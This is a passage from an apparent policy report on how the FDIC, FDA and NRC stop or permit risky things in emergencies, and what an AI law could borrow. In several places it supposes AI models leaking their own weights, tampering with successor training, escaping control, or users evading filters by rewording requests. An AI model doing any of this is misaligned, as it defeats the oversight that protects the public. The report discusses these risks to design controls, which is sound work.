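To make that promise, the government needed the systemic risk exception. The FDIC must normally choose whatever costs its insurance fund least, which often means large depositors lose some of their money. The exception lets it spend more if the cheapest course would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board must recommend it in writing, and the Treasury Secretary must approve it after consulting the President. Both boards voted unanimously to recommend the exception,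 and Secretary Janet Yellen approved it. They did the same for Signature Bank, which New York closed that Sunday.

Regulators could move this fast because Congress had written the procedure in 1991 and they had already used it in 2008. They didn't have to spend the weekend working out who was in charge. The law also requires other banks to repay the insurance fund's losses and the GAO to review each use of the exception.

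California could close the bank without anyone else's vote. The bank had run out of cash, which anyone could check in its accounts. The guarantee did require votes, and it rested on a forecast of what other banks' customers would do on Monday. An AI law could divide decisions the same way. One official could order a short stop after a verifiable event, such as finding a model's weights on an unauthorized server. If the stop were based on a prediction that the model will help somebody build a weapon, the law could require several officials to agree.

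Agreement between two cabinet secretaries would be a weaker check than agreement between two boards, because the President who appointed the secretaries can dismiss them at any time, while Fed governors serve terms of up to 14 years. The government's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), could supply the technical finding, but it is part of the Commerce Department and answers to one of those secretaries.

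### What the supervisors already knew

Regulators handled that weekend better than they had supervised Silicon Valley Bank over the previous two years. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published an unusually frank review of its own supervision of the bank. The review found that supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable the bank had become as it roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. When they did find problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

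In late 2021, supervisors criticized the bank's planning for a sudden loss of deposits. In 2022 they downgraded its management, and in August they began to draft a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement committing the bank to improve. They were still drafting it when the bank failed about seven months later. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had. Its own models had also shown the danger from rising interest rates, and its managers responded by changing the models' assumptions.

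Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure in recent years to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before reaching a conclusion. Each extra round of evidence-gathering may have seemed fair to the bank, but together these rounds used up the time in which a less disruptive remedy was still possible. An AI regulator could easily do the same, since tests of a model rarely prove anything beyond doubt and the developer will usually know more about the model than the regulator does. One solution is to give every serious finding a deadline, after which a modest restriction takes effect automatically unless a senior official decides otherwise in writing.

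### A plan for taking over a model

On Monday, March 13, Silicon Valley Bank's customers could use their accounts again. The FDIC had moved the deposits into a temporary "bridge bank", which it ran until First Citizens Bank bought most of the business two weeks later. The shareholders lost their investment and the top managers lost their jobs, but customers' payments went through. Closing a bank is tolerable because the FDIC, as receiver, has done it hundreds of times. Large banks must also file plans for how they could be wound down, called resolution plans or, often, living wills.

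No agency has this job for AI. If a government took a widely used model offline today, the model's customers would have to manage on their own. A plan for a model service would need to cover much the same questions as a plan for a bank.

| A bank's receiver needs | A model's receiver would need |
|---|---|
| A list of depositors and what the bank owes them | A list of customers, starting with hospitals, utilities and others that can't easily switch |
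| Control of the accounts | Control of the weights and of every server that runs them |
| Staff who keep payments moving | Engineers who have agreed to stay, and cloud companies that may not cancel because of the takeover |
| Cash for withdrawals | Money for computing power, set aside in advance |
| A buyer or a bridge bank | A safer model that customers can use instead |

The last row is the difficult one. Dollars are interchangeable between banks, but customers build their products around a particular model's behavior, and a replacement may break them. A competitor may also lack the spare computing power to take on millions of new users overnight. The FDIC's failed search for a buyer is another reason not to rely on a competitor. The developer's previous model is probably the best substitute, because the company already knows how to run it and can use the same servers.

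The FDIC could stop a run by keeping a bank open for its depositors, but a receiver that keeps a dangerous model running prolongs the danger. The plan therefore has to cover two situations. If the company is bankrupt or its managers have lost control of it, but the model is safe, the receiver should keep the service running and look for a new owner. If the model is the problem, the receiver should move customers to the substitute in stages. It could first cut off new accounts and the dangerous functions, then ordinary users, and finally hospitals and utilities, unless the danger requires stopping everything at once. In both cases, it should secure the weights and records so that the developer can contest the order and investigators can find out what happened.

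Someone also has to rehearse the plan. The Federal Reserve's review found that Silicon Valley Bank did not test its ability to borrow from the Fed in 2022. The next year, it needed to borrow from the Fed in one evening. An AI developer could run a similar test by moving a small share of its real customers to the substitute model for one day each year and counting the failures.

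## How the FDA stops a drug trial or a drug on sale

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people must first give the FDA enough information to judge the risk. If something is missing, the FDA can stop the trial for that reason alone, whereas Silicon Valley Bank stayed open while the Federal Reserve's supervisors gathered more evidence about it. It is much harder for the FDA to quickly stop a drug it has already approved for sale.

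### The 30-day wait and the clinical hold

The company or university behind a trial, called the sponsor, files an investigational new drug application describing the drug, the animal tests and the planned trial. Under federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, the sponsor must then wait 30 days. If the FDA doesn't object, the trial may begin.

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, either during the waiting period or at any time afterwards. If the trial has not started, nobody may receive the drug. If it has started, no new participants may join, and those already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. A partial hold stops only some of the work.

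For a phase 1 trial, a small early trial that mainly tests safety, the main grounds for a hold are these:

- the trial would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk;
- the researchers are not qualified;
- the brochure that tells them about the drug is misleading, wrong or seriously incomplete;
- the application lacks information that the FDA needs to assess the risk.

Later trials, which are larger and test whether the drug works, must also have a design that can answer their question. The FDA left that requirement out for phase 1 because it didn't want to impede new ideas so early, and it accepted that a few poorly designed studies would go ahead.

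FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples of problems with drug trials. A drug may contain impurities that the sponsor has not studied well enough, or the sponsor may plan to dose all participants at the same time, even though the drug could cause a sudden reaction.

The FDA tries to settle the problem with the sponsor before imposing a hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It can impose the hold by telephone, with a brief explanation, and must send its reasons in writing within 30 days. The director of the division that reviews the drug makes the decision, and an internal manual, FDA (2018), bars directors from delegating it.

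Once the sponsor has answered every point raised in a hold, the FDA must reply within 30 days. Even if the FDA misses that deadline, the trial can't restart until the agency agrees, whereas a new trial can begin if the FDA doesn't respond. A hold has no expiry date, unlike the SEC's ten-day suspensions, but the sponsor can appeal within the agency.

Drug companies wanted more protection from holds when the FDA wrote these rules in 1987. One comment asked for 48 hours' notice before a safety hold, and another asked that every other kind of hold wait until the sponsor had used up its appeals. The FDA refused both requests in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the explanation it published with the rules. It argued that its reviewers had little time, since trials could begin after 30 days and could later change direction without advance notice. It also extended its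 own deadline for giving written reasons from 15 days to 30. But it agreed to name the exact studies that each hold covers, and said that one unqualified researcher would not ordinarily stop the work of the others.

### How often the FDA uses holds

The FDA lets most drug trials go ahead. In fiscal year 2013 its drug center received 1,410 new applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within the first 30 days. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason for a hold, followed by problems with the trial plan and then with the animal tests. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

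A separate center handles vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products, and it used to impose holds much more often. Its hold rate fell from 26% in fiscal 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of fiscal 2024, according to RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024). An FDA official credited staff training, new internal procedures and earlier talks with sponsors. The products are very unlikely to have become three times safer in three years, so many of the earlier holds were probably avoidable.

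Published totals of clinical holds differ, evidently because they count different things. Genetic Literacy Project's *FDA pauses studies of experimental drugs more often than it used to* (2023) reposts a *Wall Street Journal* count of 664 halts a year from 2017 to 2021, up from 557 a year in the previous five years. Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* gives 380 for the drug center in fiscal 2022, a 12-year high. It is clearer that the newest kinds of treatment receive the most holds. Clinical Leader (2024) cites an analysis in which cell and gene therapies made up 2% of listed trials but 40% of holds. Frontier AI models would probably also be halted unusually often, because regulators have so little experience with them.

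These counts leave out the work that sponsors do to avoid a hold. In FDA's *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), a senior official acknowledges that sponsors routinely submit too much data for fear of a hold, which delays trials. In September 2026 the agency opened a pilot program in which it reviews parts of an application as they arrive, which FDA (2026) hopes will reveal problems sooner. The 30-day clock starts only when the last part arrives (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

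### A missed alarm in Philadelphia

In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a mild form of an inherited liver disorder, took part in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers infused a modified cold virus into the artery supplying his liver. He died four days later of a severe immune reaction, and the researchers stopped the trial.

The FDA spent two months inspecting the institute that ran the trial. On January 21, 2000, it suspended all eight of the institute's gene-therapy trials, as Halim reported in *Gene Therapy Institute Faces Uphill Battle*. The agency doubted that the institute could supervise any of them safely.

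Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* recounts that earlier participants had suffered liver reactions so serious that the trial's own plan required a pause. The researchers carried on and did not immediately tell the FDA. According to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*, the university replied that the FDA had held full reports of those reactions for more than six months when it approved the next stage in August 1999, which would mean that the FDA also missed the warning.

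Late reporting was normal in gene-therapy trials. A Senate hearing in February 2000 revealed that researchers had filed only 39 of 691 reports of serious adverse events on time. Some AI developers have promised to pause if a model crosses certain thresholds. The Penn trial had a similar rule, which failed because the people who had to apply it had a strong interest in continuing and nobody outside was checking.

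The case also shows why the FDA values the hold so much. In guidance on misconduct by researchers, the FDA explains that its other penalties may come too late to protect people in the same researcher's other trials. It began proceedings to disqualify the institute's director in November 2000, which ended in a settlement in February 2005, more than two years after the institute closed.

### Forty more days in America

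On September 6, 2020, AstraZeneca and the University of Oxford paused their Covid-19 vaccine trials worldwide because a British participant had fallen ill. The British trial had resumed by September 13 (Baker, 2020, *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine is back on track after getting the green light*). The American trial stayed on hold until October 23. By then, the United States was the only country where the trial was still suspended (Medical Xpress, 2020, *Clinical trial for AstraZeneca/Oxford Covid-19 vaccine has resumed in US*).

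The FDA reviewed data from the trials abroad and, according to the University of Oxford (2020), "reached the same conclusion" as the other regulators. It had reason to be careful, because the trial would give the vaccine to thousands of healthy people. But 40 days was a long delay in a pandemic, and the 30-day deadline did little to shorten it, because that deadline starts only when the sponsor has answered everything the FDA asked.

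An AI regulator could face the same disagreement with a foreign counterpart. If Britain cleared a model and the United States did not, the developer could sell it in Britain, and Americans would face many of the same dangers from people using it there. Regulators who shared their test results from the start would at least know whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

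### When the drug is already on sale

A company with an approved drug has already satisfied the FDA, and patients may depend on the drug. The government must therefore meet stricter legal requirements to stop sales than to stop a trial.

| Measure | Who decides | Required finding | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold | Division director | One of the listed grounds, including missing information | None required; the sponsor can ask for reconsideration |
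| Immediate end to a testing program | Director of an FDA center | Immediate and substantial danger to people's health | Afterwards |
| Immediate suspension of a biological product's licence | FDA Commissioner | Grounds for revoking the licence, and a danger to health | Afterwards |
| Immediate suspension of an approved drug | Health Secretary, who may not delegate the decision | Imminent hazard to public health | Afterwards, expedited |
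| Ordinary withdrawal of an approved drug | FDA | For example, new evidence that the drug is unsafe or doesn't work | Before |

Ordinary withdrawal of a drug's approval can take years. In October 2020 the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found no benefit. The FDA withdrew its approval in April 2023.

Health Secretaries have almost never used the imminent-hazard power. The famous case is phenformin, a diabetes pill that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA's advisers recommended taking it off the market in October 1976, and the agency began an ordinary withdrawal the next spring. On July 25, 1977, after a petition from a consumer group, Secretary Joseph Califano declared an imminent hazard, but he gave doctors 90 days to move their patients to other treatments. Several doctors sued to keep the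 drug, but a federal judge refused to block the order. He accepted that a hazard could be imminent if serious harm was likely during the ordinary proceedings, even if there was no sudden crisis.

Because its formal powers are so heavy, the FDA usually asks a company to stop selling a product, and the company usually agrees. In July 2025, Sarepta refused to stop selling Elevidys, its gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. Two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment, and Sarepta had stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who couldn't walk. News had since come out that a third person had died after receiving a related Sarepta therapy in a trial.

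On July 18 the FDA put Sarepta's trials of related therapies on hold, which bound the company immediately. The same day it asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused because it saw no new safety problem for patients who could still walk. Three days later it agreed to stop, and its chief executive spoke of the need for a good working relationship with the FDA. On July 28 the agency said shipments could resume for patients who could walk. In November it limited the approved use to those patients and added its strongest kind of warning.

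The final result was close to what Sarepta had first offered. The FDA may still have been right to ask for a short pause while it investigated the deaths. But a request comes without a formal finding, a deadline or an appeal, and this one worked mainly because Sarepta needed the FDA's approval for its other products. An AI regulator that relied on requests would need similar leverage over developers, and outsiders could not easily tell whether it was using that leverage fairly.

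A law for AI could avoid part of the problem by treating the first few months after a model's release as a late trial phase. The regulator could still impose a hold during those months and would need a stronger finding only afterwards. Customers would know to keep another model ready.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

Several writers want AI developers to need approval before they release a model, as drug companies do before they sell a drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes two approvals for the largest projects, one before large-scale training and one before deployment. The AI Now Institute, a research group that favors tighter control of the technology industry, discussed the idea with former officials, doctors, lawyers and computer scientists. According to its report, *Lessons from the FDA for AI*, the main attraction is that developers would have to prove a product is safe. At present,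 journalists, researchers and users often have to find the harm after release. The report also warns that approval could become a formality, or that the industry could capture its regulator.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a major history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that simply copying the FDA's approach would work for AI. It is harder to say where one AI product ends and the next begins than it is for drugs, which are fixed substances for stated diseases. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely the worst harms from AI are, and those harms can spread far beyond the person using the model. Carpenter and Ezell think better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could reduce these difficulties.

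Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, opposes FDA-style vetting because he expects it to become political and to punish companies the government dislikes. Yet he thinks the White House's informal handling of frontier models in the summer of 2026 may be worse. The FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, and he would expect a system set up by Congress to publish its reasons and allow appeals.

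Most of the debate about using the FDA as a template for AI concerns approval, which for a drug usually follows years of trials. The clinical hold is easier to copy because the regulator needs only a filing, some time to read it and a specific reason to object. It doesn't have to certify that anything is safe, which nobody can yet do for a frontier model.

### A short wait and a complete file

At the pace METR measured in November 2026, the length of task that models can complete grows by about a fifth in 30 days. A 30-day wait would therefore be a real setback for an AI developer, but a bearable one if its main competitors had to wait too. The FDA's later deadlines would do more harm. If a regulator used the whole wait, took 30 days to write down its reasons and another 30 to consider the developer's answer, the best models elsewhere could by then complete tasks about 75% longer. An AI regulator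 should have to give its reasons within a few days and answer a developer's complete response within a week or two.

Under the FDA's rule, a trial may go ahead if the agency does nothing. If the same rule applied to AI models, an overworked regulator would let some through unexamined. If models needed explicit approval instead, the regulator could block one simply by not reviewing it. The FDA's rule seems better, provided that the regulator can still impose a hold later.

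A wait before training would give the regulator less to examine, because the model wouldn't exist yet. The developer could offer forecasts based on smaller models, much as drug companies offer animal tests. The Penn trial is a reason for caution about such forecasts, since Steinbrook reports that monkeys given the same dose as Gelsinger, adjusted for body weight, had only minor liver problems. Still, before training starts, a developer can show how it will protect the weights and when it will stop to run tests, and these plans are much harder to fix halfway through.

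The FDA's power to stop a trial for missing information is the most useful part of its system as a template for regulating AI. Even when a regulator can't prove that a model is dangerous, it can easily check whether the developer has submitted a test of how much the model helps with biological weapons, and a judge can check this too.

This only works if the regulator publishes in advance a list of what a complete file contains. Otherwise it can always ask for one more test, and a hostile official could keep a model off the market without calling it dangerous. Developers would also do what drug sponsors do and send in thousands of pages to be safe. The list should be short, and a senior official should have to explain in writing any request for something that isn't on it.

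### Holding part of a model

With a partial hold, the FDA can stop the risky part of a program and let the rest continue. In 2019 it placed one on a gene therapy for spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The therapy was already on sale as an infusion into a vein. Novartis was also testing it as an injection into the fluid around the spine, and an experiment in monkeys found damage to nerve cells. The FDA stopped only the trials of the spinal injection. *Intrathecal Onasemnogene Abeparvovec for Sitting, Nonambulatory Patients with Spinal Muscular Atrophy* reports that the FDA lifted the hold on July 30, 2021, after longer animal studies.

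Another partial hold, in December 2019, applied to patients under 14 taking palovarotene, which seemed to make children's bones stop growing too early. *Palovarotene for patients with multiple hereditary exostosis*, the report on one of the affected trials, reports that all recruitment and dosing in that trial stopped, and that it ended permanently in March 2020. A regulator should therefore check how much of a project could continue before it calls a hold partial.

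A partial hold on an AI model could turn off a function, such as help with laboratory work on viruses, or limit it to certain users. It could also keep the model from running programs on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Fable returned to the market in 2026 with limits of this general kind. Londoño notes that its new safeguards restrict what it can do and pass more requests to weaker models.

These limits are easier to get around than the FDA's. A clinic knows how old its patients are and can refuse to inject those in the restricted age group, but an AI user can lie about who he is or reword a forbidden question. A hold on a group of users will work best where the developer already checks identities, as it can with business customers. If people keep getting around a filter, a partial hold that relies on the same filter won't help much, and the developer may have to remove the ability from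 the model or restrict the whole model to approved users. No partial hold is possible once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can then run the full model on their own computers.

### What would count as phase 1

The FDA's waiting period comes before the first person takes the drug. A waiting period before an AI model's public release would come after the model's first use, because developers usually use a new model inside the company first. Employees use it to write code and do research, and some of the dangers that Wasil and colleagues described could arise then, such as a model that automates AI research and escapes control. The closest match to a first dose is the moment the model can first change something outside a sealed test, including the company's own software.

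Phase 1 trials are safer than later ones partly because they are small, so a poisonous drug harms a few dozen people at most. The danger from an AI model depends little on its number of users, since a single copy with access to the right servers could leak its own weights or tamper with the next model's training. The stages of a model's release should therefore depend on what the model can access. It might start with no internet connection and no permission to change files, then work for a small team that logs everything the model does, and only then be released to the rest of the company and on to selected customers. The regulator could impose a hold at any stage.

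Developers would object that they produce new versions all the time and can't wait 30 days for each one. The FDA dealt with a similar problem by letting sponsors amend a trial without a new wait. An AI developer could likewise file once for each major model, and again only when the model was about to get much wider access or had shown a dangerous capability in testing that earlier versions had not shown.

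The developer would also have to report accidents during internal use. Drug sponsors have up to 15 days to report most serious and unexpected reactions, which would be too slow for an AI model that had got into systems it was not supposed to reach. Another reason to involve an outsider at this stage is that the people an escaped model might harm would not have been asked for their consent. People who join a drug trial have to agree to it first, though Gelsinger's father said afterwards that his family's consent had not been informed.

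## How the FDA allows unapproved products in an emergency

The FDA can use a clinical hold to keep a drug from patients until it has enough evidence about the drug. Under section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can also issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which lets people use a product before that evidence exists. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the FDA issued EUAs for tests, drugs, masks, ventilators and vaccines, with very mixed results.

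### From emergency to authorization

The text of section 564, in the U.S. Code's *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies*, sets out five steps.

1. A cabinet secretary determines that there is an emergency, or a significant potential for one. The Homeland Security Secretary judges the risk of an attack at home with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents, the Defense Secretary judges threats to troops, and the Health Secretary judges threats to public health. (The Health Secretary can also rely on an earlier finding of a "material threat".)
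2. The Health Secretary declares that circumstances justify the emergency use of a kind of product, such as tests for a new virus.
3. The FDA, to which the Secretary has delegated the decision, considers each product. It must conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening, that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.
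4. The FDA attaches conditions. As far as practicable, patients must learn that the product is unapproved and that they may refuse it, and manufacturers must keep records and report harm. The FDA may also limit who distributes the product, who administers it and who receives it.
5. The authorization lasts until the Secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes it. The FDA can revoke it if the product no longer meets the criteria, or if "other circumstances" make revocation appropriate to protect public health or safety.

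The "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than ordinary approval, according to FDA guidance quoted by Parasidis, Berman and Zettler (2021). For a test, a manufacturer's emergency application runs to 100 or 200 pages, compared with about 2,000 for full approval, according to GAO's *FDA Took Steps to Help Make Tests Available* (2022).

Section 564 also commits these decisions to "agency discretion", which leaves courts little room to review them. The FDA must publish its reasons when it grants or revokes an authorization, but section 564 doesn't require it to publish reasons for a refusal.

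### A month with one test

On February 4, 2020, the Health Secretary issued the determination and the declaration for Covid-19 tests. The same day, the FDA authorized a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), having received the complete application the day before.

CDC sent the test to 115 laboratories, and by February 12 it knew that 26 public health laboratories were having trouble with one component. *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the FDA had assumed dozens of these laboratories were testing. On February 21, CDC told the FDA that only seven were. An FDA official then visited CDC and concluded that the test's design was sound but that contamination during manufacturing had spoiled it.

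Nobody else had an authorized test until February 29, and the declaration had made it harder for others to provide one. Hospital laboratories often develop tests for their own patients, and the FDA had long allowed this without its approval. Once the declaration took effect, they needed an EUA. *Proposal for a national diagnostics action plan for the United States* concludes that this requirement "initially complicated and slowed" the laboratories' own tests. *Proceedings of the Clinical Microbiology Open 2022* adds that many laboratories had no experience with FDA applications. Until February, the FDA also wanted the applications on paper. In *Preparing for the next pandemic*, a Florida health official recalls that his department "sat on our hands" for almost all of February because it had heard that using its own test would put federal funding at risk.

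But the EUA procedure was only part of the problem. The FDA told GAO that until the end of February no developer except CDC had sent it data from patient samples. Samples of the virus were scarce, and 173 of 226 developers in the inspector general's survey had at least some difficulty getting material to validate their tests. So it is hard to know how many days the country would have gained without the EUA requirement. Relying on a single supplier probably did at least as much damage as the requirement did.

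On February 29 the FDA changed its policy to let qualified laboratories use their own tests as soon as they had validated them and notified the agency. The laboratories then had 15 business days to submit a full application. By May 11, 245 laboratories had signed up. But when the FDA analyzed 125 applications for laboratories' own tests, it found problems with the design or validation of 82.

### Antibody tests without review

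The FDA was more lenient still with antibody tests, which show whether someone has had the virus. From March 16, 2020, a company could sell one without an EUA if it validated the test itself, notified the FDA and included certain warnings. According to the trade publication MD+DI, the number on the market grew from 37 at the end of March to about 164 at the end of April. Some worked poorly, and others were falsely marketed as FDA-approved or able to diagnose a current infection. By early May, the FDA had reviewed only 12 of the tests.

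On May 4 the FDA gave manufacturers ten business days to apply. It also had the National Cancer Institute test the products independently. By early 2021 the FDA had found that two-thirds of the applications for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. It eventually removed more than 260 antibody tests from the list of those it would tolerate. In February 2021 two senior officials admitted that the policy had been "flawed", and CNN's *FDA moved too fast to authorize coronavirus antibody tests* (2021) reported that the agency would not repeat it.

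The FDA was slower to end its leniency towards diagnostic tests. In September 2021, laboratories could still use 370 tests that the FDA had not reviewed. Officials told GAO that the risks had begun to outweigh the benefits, but the FDA did not start to phase out the policy until November. It had never decided what would end the policy, and GAO recommended that it decide this before the next emergency.

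### Hydroxychloroquine and the vaccines

On March 28, 2020, the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, two old malaria drugs that President Trump had publicly praised. The authorization covered hospital patients with Covid-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The evidence was mainly laboratory experiments and reports on small numbers of patients. Rick Bright, who headed the federal agency that requested the authorization, later said in a whistleblower complaint that he had resisted pressure to make the drugs available much more widely.

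The FDA revoked the authorization on June 15, after 79 days. By then a large British trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and the drug could disturb heart rhythm. The revocation process worked fairly well, but the authorization's conditions had less effect because hydroxychloroquine was already approved for other diseases and any doctor could prescribe it for Covid-19. The authorization gave official support to a drug that people were already rushing to get, while patients with lupus, who depend on it, struggled to fill their prescriptions.

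The FDA set out its standards for vaccines in advance. In June 2020 it said a vaccine should reduce cases by at least 50% compared with a placebo. In October it added that, before an EUA, at least half the trial participants should have been followed for two months after their last dose. White House officials resisted the two-month rule, which made an authorization before the November election almost impossible, but the FDA published it anyway.

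Pfizer's vaccine then reduced cases by about 95% in a trial with some 44,000 participants. The FDA authorized it on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later. Section 564 required only that these vaccines "may be effective", the same standard that applied to hydroxychloroquine. The FDA asked for much more because it expected many millions of healthy people to receive them. Once its numerical requirements were public, nobody could quietly lower them.

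### How long the authority lasted

The public health emergency ended on May 11, 2023, but the EUAs continued, because they depend on separate declarations under section 564. Those declarations used to expire after a year unless the Secretary renewed them, but Congress removed that limit. As recently as January 2026, FDA's *Authorization of Emergency Use of Certain Medical Devices During COVID–19* (2026) announced authorizations under one of these declarations.

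On June 29, 2026, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. found that circumstances no longer justified the declarations. The FDA says that the declarations for tests and other devices end on December 26, 2026. Those for drugs and biological products end on June 29, 2027, according to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, more than four years after the public health emergency ended. RAPS reported that Kennedy's department said it wanted to show that emergency powers are "temporary and targeted". HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended a related protection against lawsuits to the end of 2029.

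Some of this delay is defensible. The antiviral Paxlovid, for example, has full approval for certain adults but only an EUA for adolescents, who would lose access to the drug if the authorization ended overnight. A permission is harder to end than a stop order because people come to depend on what it allows.

The vaccine authorizations ended earlier, on August 27, 2025, when the FDA revoked the remaining three, for the Pfizer, Moderna and Novavax vaccines. The FDA explained in *Revocation of Emergency Use of Three Biological Products* (2025) that approved vaccines now existed for people over 65 and for younger people with a condition that puts them at high risk, and that widespread immunity had made severe illness rarer. It said safety concerns "were not the basis" for the decision. The new approvals did not cover healthy younger people. The youngest children lost Pfizer's vaccine, according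 to Contemporary Pediatrics' *FDA pulls clearance of Pfizer, BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for children under 5*. The vaccines the FDA approved in August 2026 were again for people over 65 and younger people with chronic conditions, according to CIDRAP's *FDA approves new COVID vaccines*.

The FDA based the revocation on the "other circumstances" clause, so it didn't have to find that the vaccines had stopped working or that everyone who lost access had an approved alternative. A clause that broad lets a new administration withdraw permission for almost any health-related reason. A similar clause in an AI law would leave hospitals and utilities unsure whether they could rely on a model from one month to the next.

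### Lending a restricted model to defenders

If the government or a developer restricts a model that is very good at breaking into computers, a temporary permit could still let the people who protect hospitals, banks and power grids use it. The government's exception for "trusted partners" in June 2026 was based on a similar idea. The parts of section 564 would carry over fairly well to such a permit.

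| Section 564 | A permit for a restricted AI model |
|---|---|
| An emergency, or a significant potential for one | Attackers are exploiting serious flaws, or probably soon will be |
| The product may be effective | In a trial, the model finds flaws that the team's present tools miss |
| Benefits outweigh risks | The team can protect its access and fix what the model finds |
| No adequate alternative | No unrestricted model can do the job |
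| Limits on who may use the product | Named people, working only on systems they own or maintain |
| Records and reports of harm | The developer logs every session, and the team reports any leak within a day |
| Revocation | The developer closes the account |

Monitoring and revoking a permit should be easier for AI than in medicine. The FDA learned about bad tests largely from reports by manufacturers, doctors and patients, and by the end of 2021 it had received more than 18,000 reports about Covid-19 tests. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can see every request and cut off a user in seconds, but it loses this advantage if the team receives a copy of the weights. Revoking the permit also doesn't remove an attack program that the model has already written, so someone has to read the logs while the permit is in force.

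When the regulator weighs benefits against risks, it would also have to count the danger to strangers whom a leaked attack program could harm.

The requirement that there be no alternative would be especially useful for AI. If an unrestricted model could do the same job, defenders would no longer need a permit. Attackers could use that model too, so there would be little reason to keep restricting the restricted one. Judging by METR's measurements of how fast models are improving, this could happen within months. A permit should therefore lapse after perhaps 60 days unless the regulator finds again that there is no alternative.

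An AI law should also avoid the mistake of February 2020, when a declaration meant to speed up testing imposed a new requirement on laboratories. Section 564 bars emergency conditions from restricting the approved uses of an approved product, but this did not protect the laboratories' own tests, which were unapproved. Security teams are in a similar position because they use AI tools that no agency has approved. The law should state that a declaration does not restrict existing lawful uses, and that stopping any of them requires a separate order.

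Small teams will need help with the application. In the inspector general's survey, 20 of 22 developers with experience of both emergency use authorization (EUA) and ordinary FDA review obtained an EUA for their first Covid-19 test, compared with 64 of 159 developers with no experience. The experienced companies may have made better tests, but the gap is large. Volunteers who maintain free software would be among the inexperienced applicants. A short form would help them if it didn't keep changing. By the end of May 2020 the FDA had revised one of its application templates six times, and some developers had to repeat experiments that had met the earlier version's requirements.

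### How much evidence to ask for

A lower standard of evidence makes errors like those of 2020 more likely, but the wording of section 564 was not their main cause. The bad antibody tests reached the market without any FDA review. The FDA did review hydroxychloroquine, but accepted weak evidence for a drug the President favored. The vaccines had to meet the same legal standard but had far better evidence because the FDA had asked for it. CDC's test passed its review and then failed because of contamination, which is a reason to check how a product performs in use as well as reviewing it beforehand.

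Refusing permission until the evidence is good can also be a serious mistake, as the shortage of tests showed. An AI regulator could require more evidence when more people would get access. A few experienced teams could start after little more than an identity and security check, because a mistake would affect few accounts and show up in the logs. Several teams should start at the same time, so that the response doesn't depend on one team the way testing depended on the CDC. Thousands of users should get access only after the first teams have shown that the model helps and that they can keep it secure.

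CAISI, the government's AI testing body, could prepare the trials and publish the minimum requirements before an emergency, whereas the National Cancer Institute began checking the antibody tests only after they were on sale. Published requirements would also help officials resist pressure to admit a favored company, because competitors could ask which requirements that company had met.

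## Immediately effective orders of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

How much evidence a regulator needs before it acts is also the hardest question about emergency orders to nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, can order a plant to shut down before its owner has had a hearing. In 1979 it closed five reactors because of a calculation error. In 2001 its staff drafted an order to close Davis-Besse in Ohio, but let the plant run almost seven weeks past the shutdown date in the draft, partly because nobody could prove that it was unsafe. By then, acid had eaten a hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

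### How an order works

The eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*, a short regulation, sets out the procedure. An order must state the violations, hazardous conditions or other facts behind it, the action the NRC proposes and the order's effective date. The company normally has 20 days to file a sworn answer that admits or denies each charge, and it can demand a hearing. Anyone else the order may harm can also ask for one.

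A company can ordinarily contest an NRC order before it takes effect. The NRC can make an order immediately effective if it finds that public health, safety or interest requires this, or that the violation was wilful. It must give its reasons.

Before the hearing, a company that receives such an order can ask the presiding officer, who acts as the judge, to set aside the order's immediate effect because it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" and lacks "adequate evidence". When the NRC proposed this early challenge, it argued that a faster hearing struck the right balance between the company's interests and the government's. The company must file its evidence with the request, and the NRC's staff then have five days to respond. The officer can hear witnesses, but neither side can demand documents from the other. The NRC (2015) later clarified that the company must first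 produce evidence against the order, but the staff must persuade the officer that their own evidence is adequate.

"Adequate" is a fairly low standard. The NRC has explained that the staff need reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a person of reasonable caution to believe the charges and to think the order necessary. This resembles what the police need for an arrest and is less than proof that the charges are probably true.

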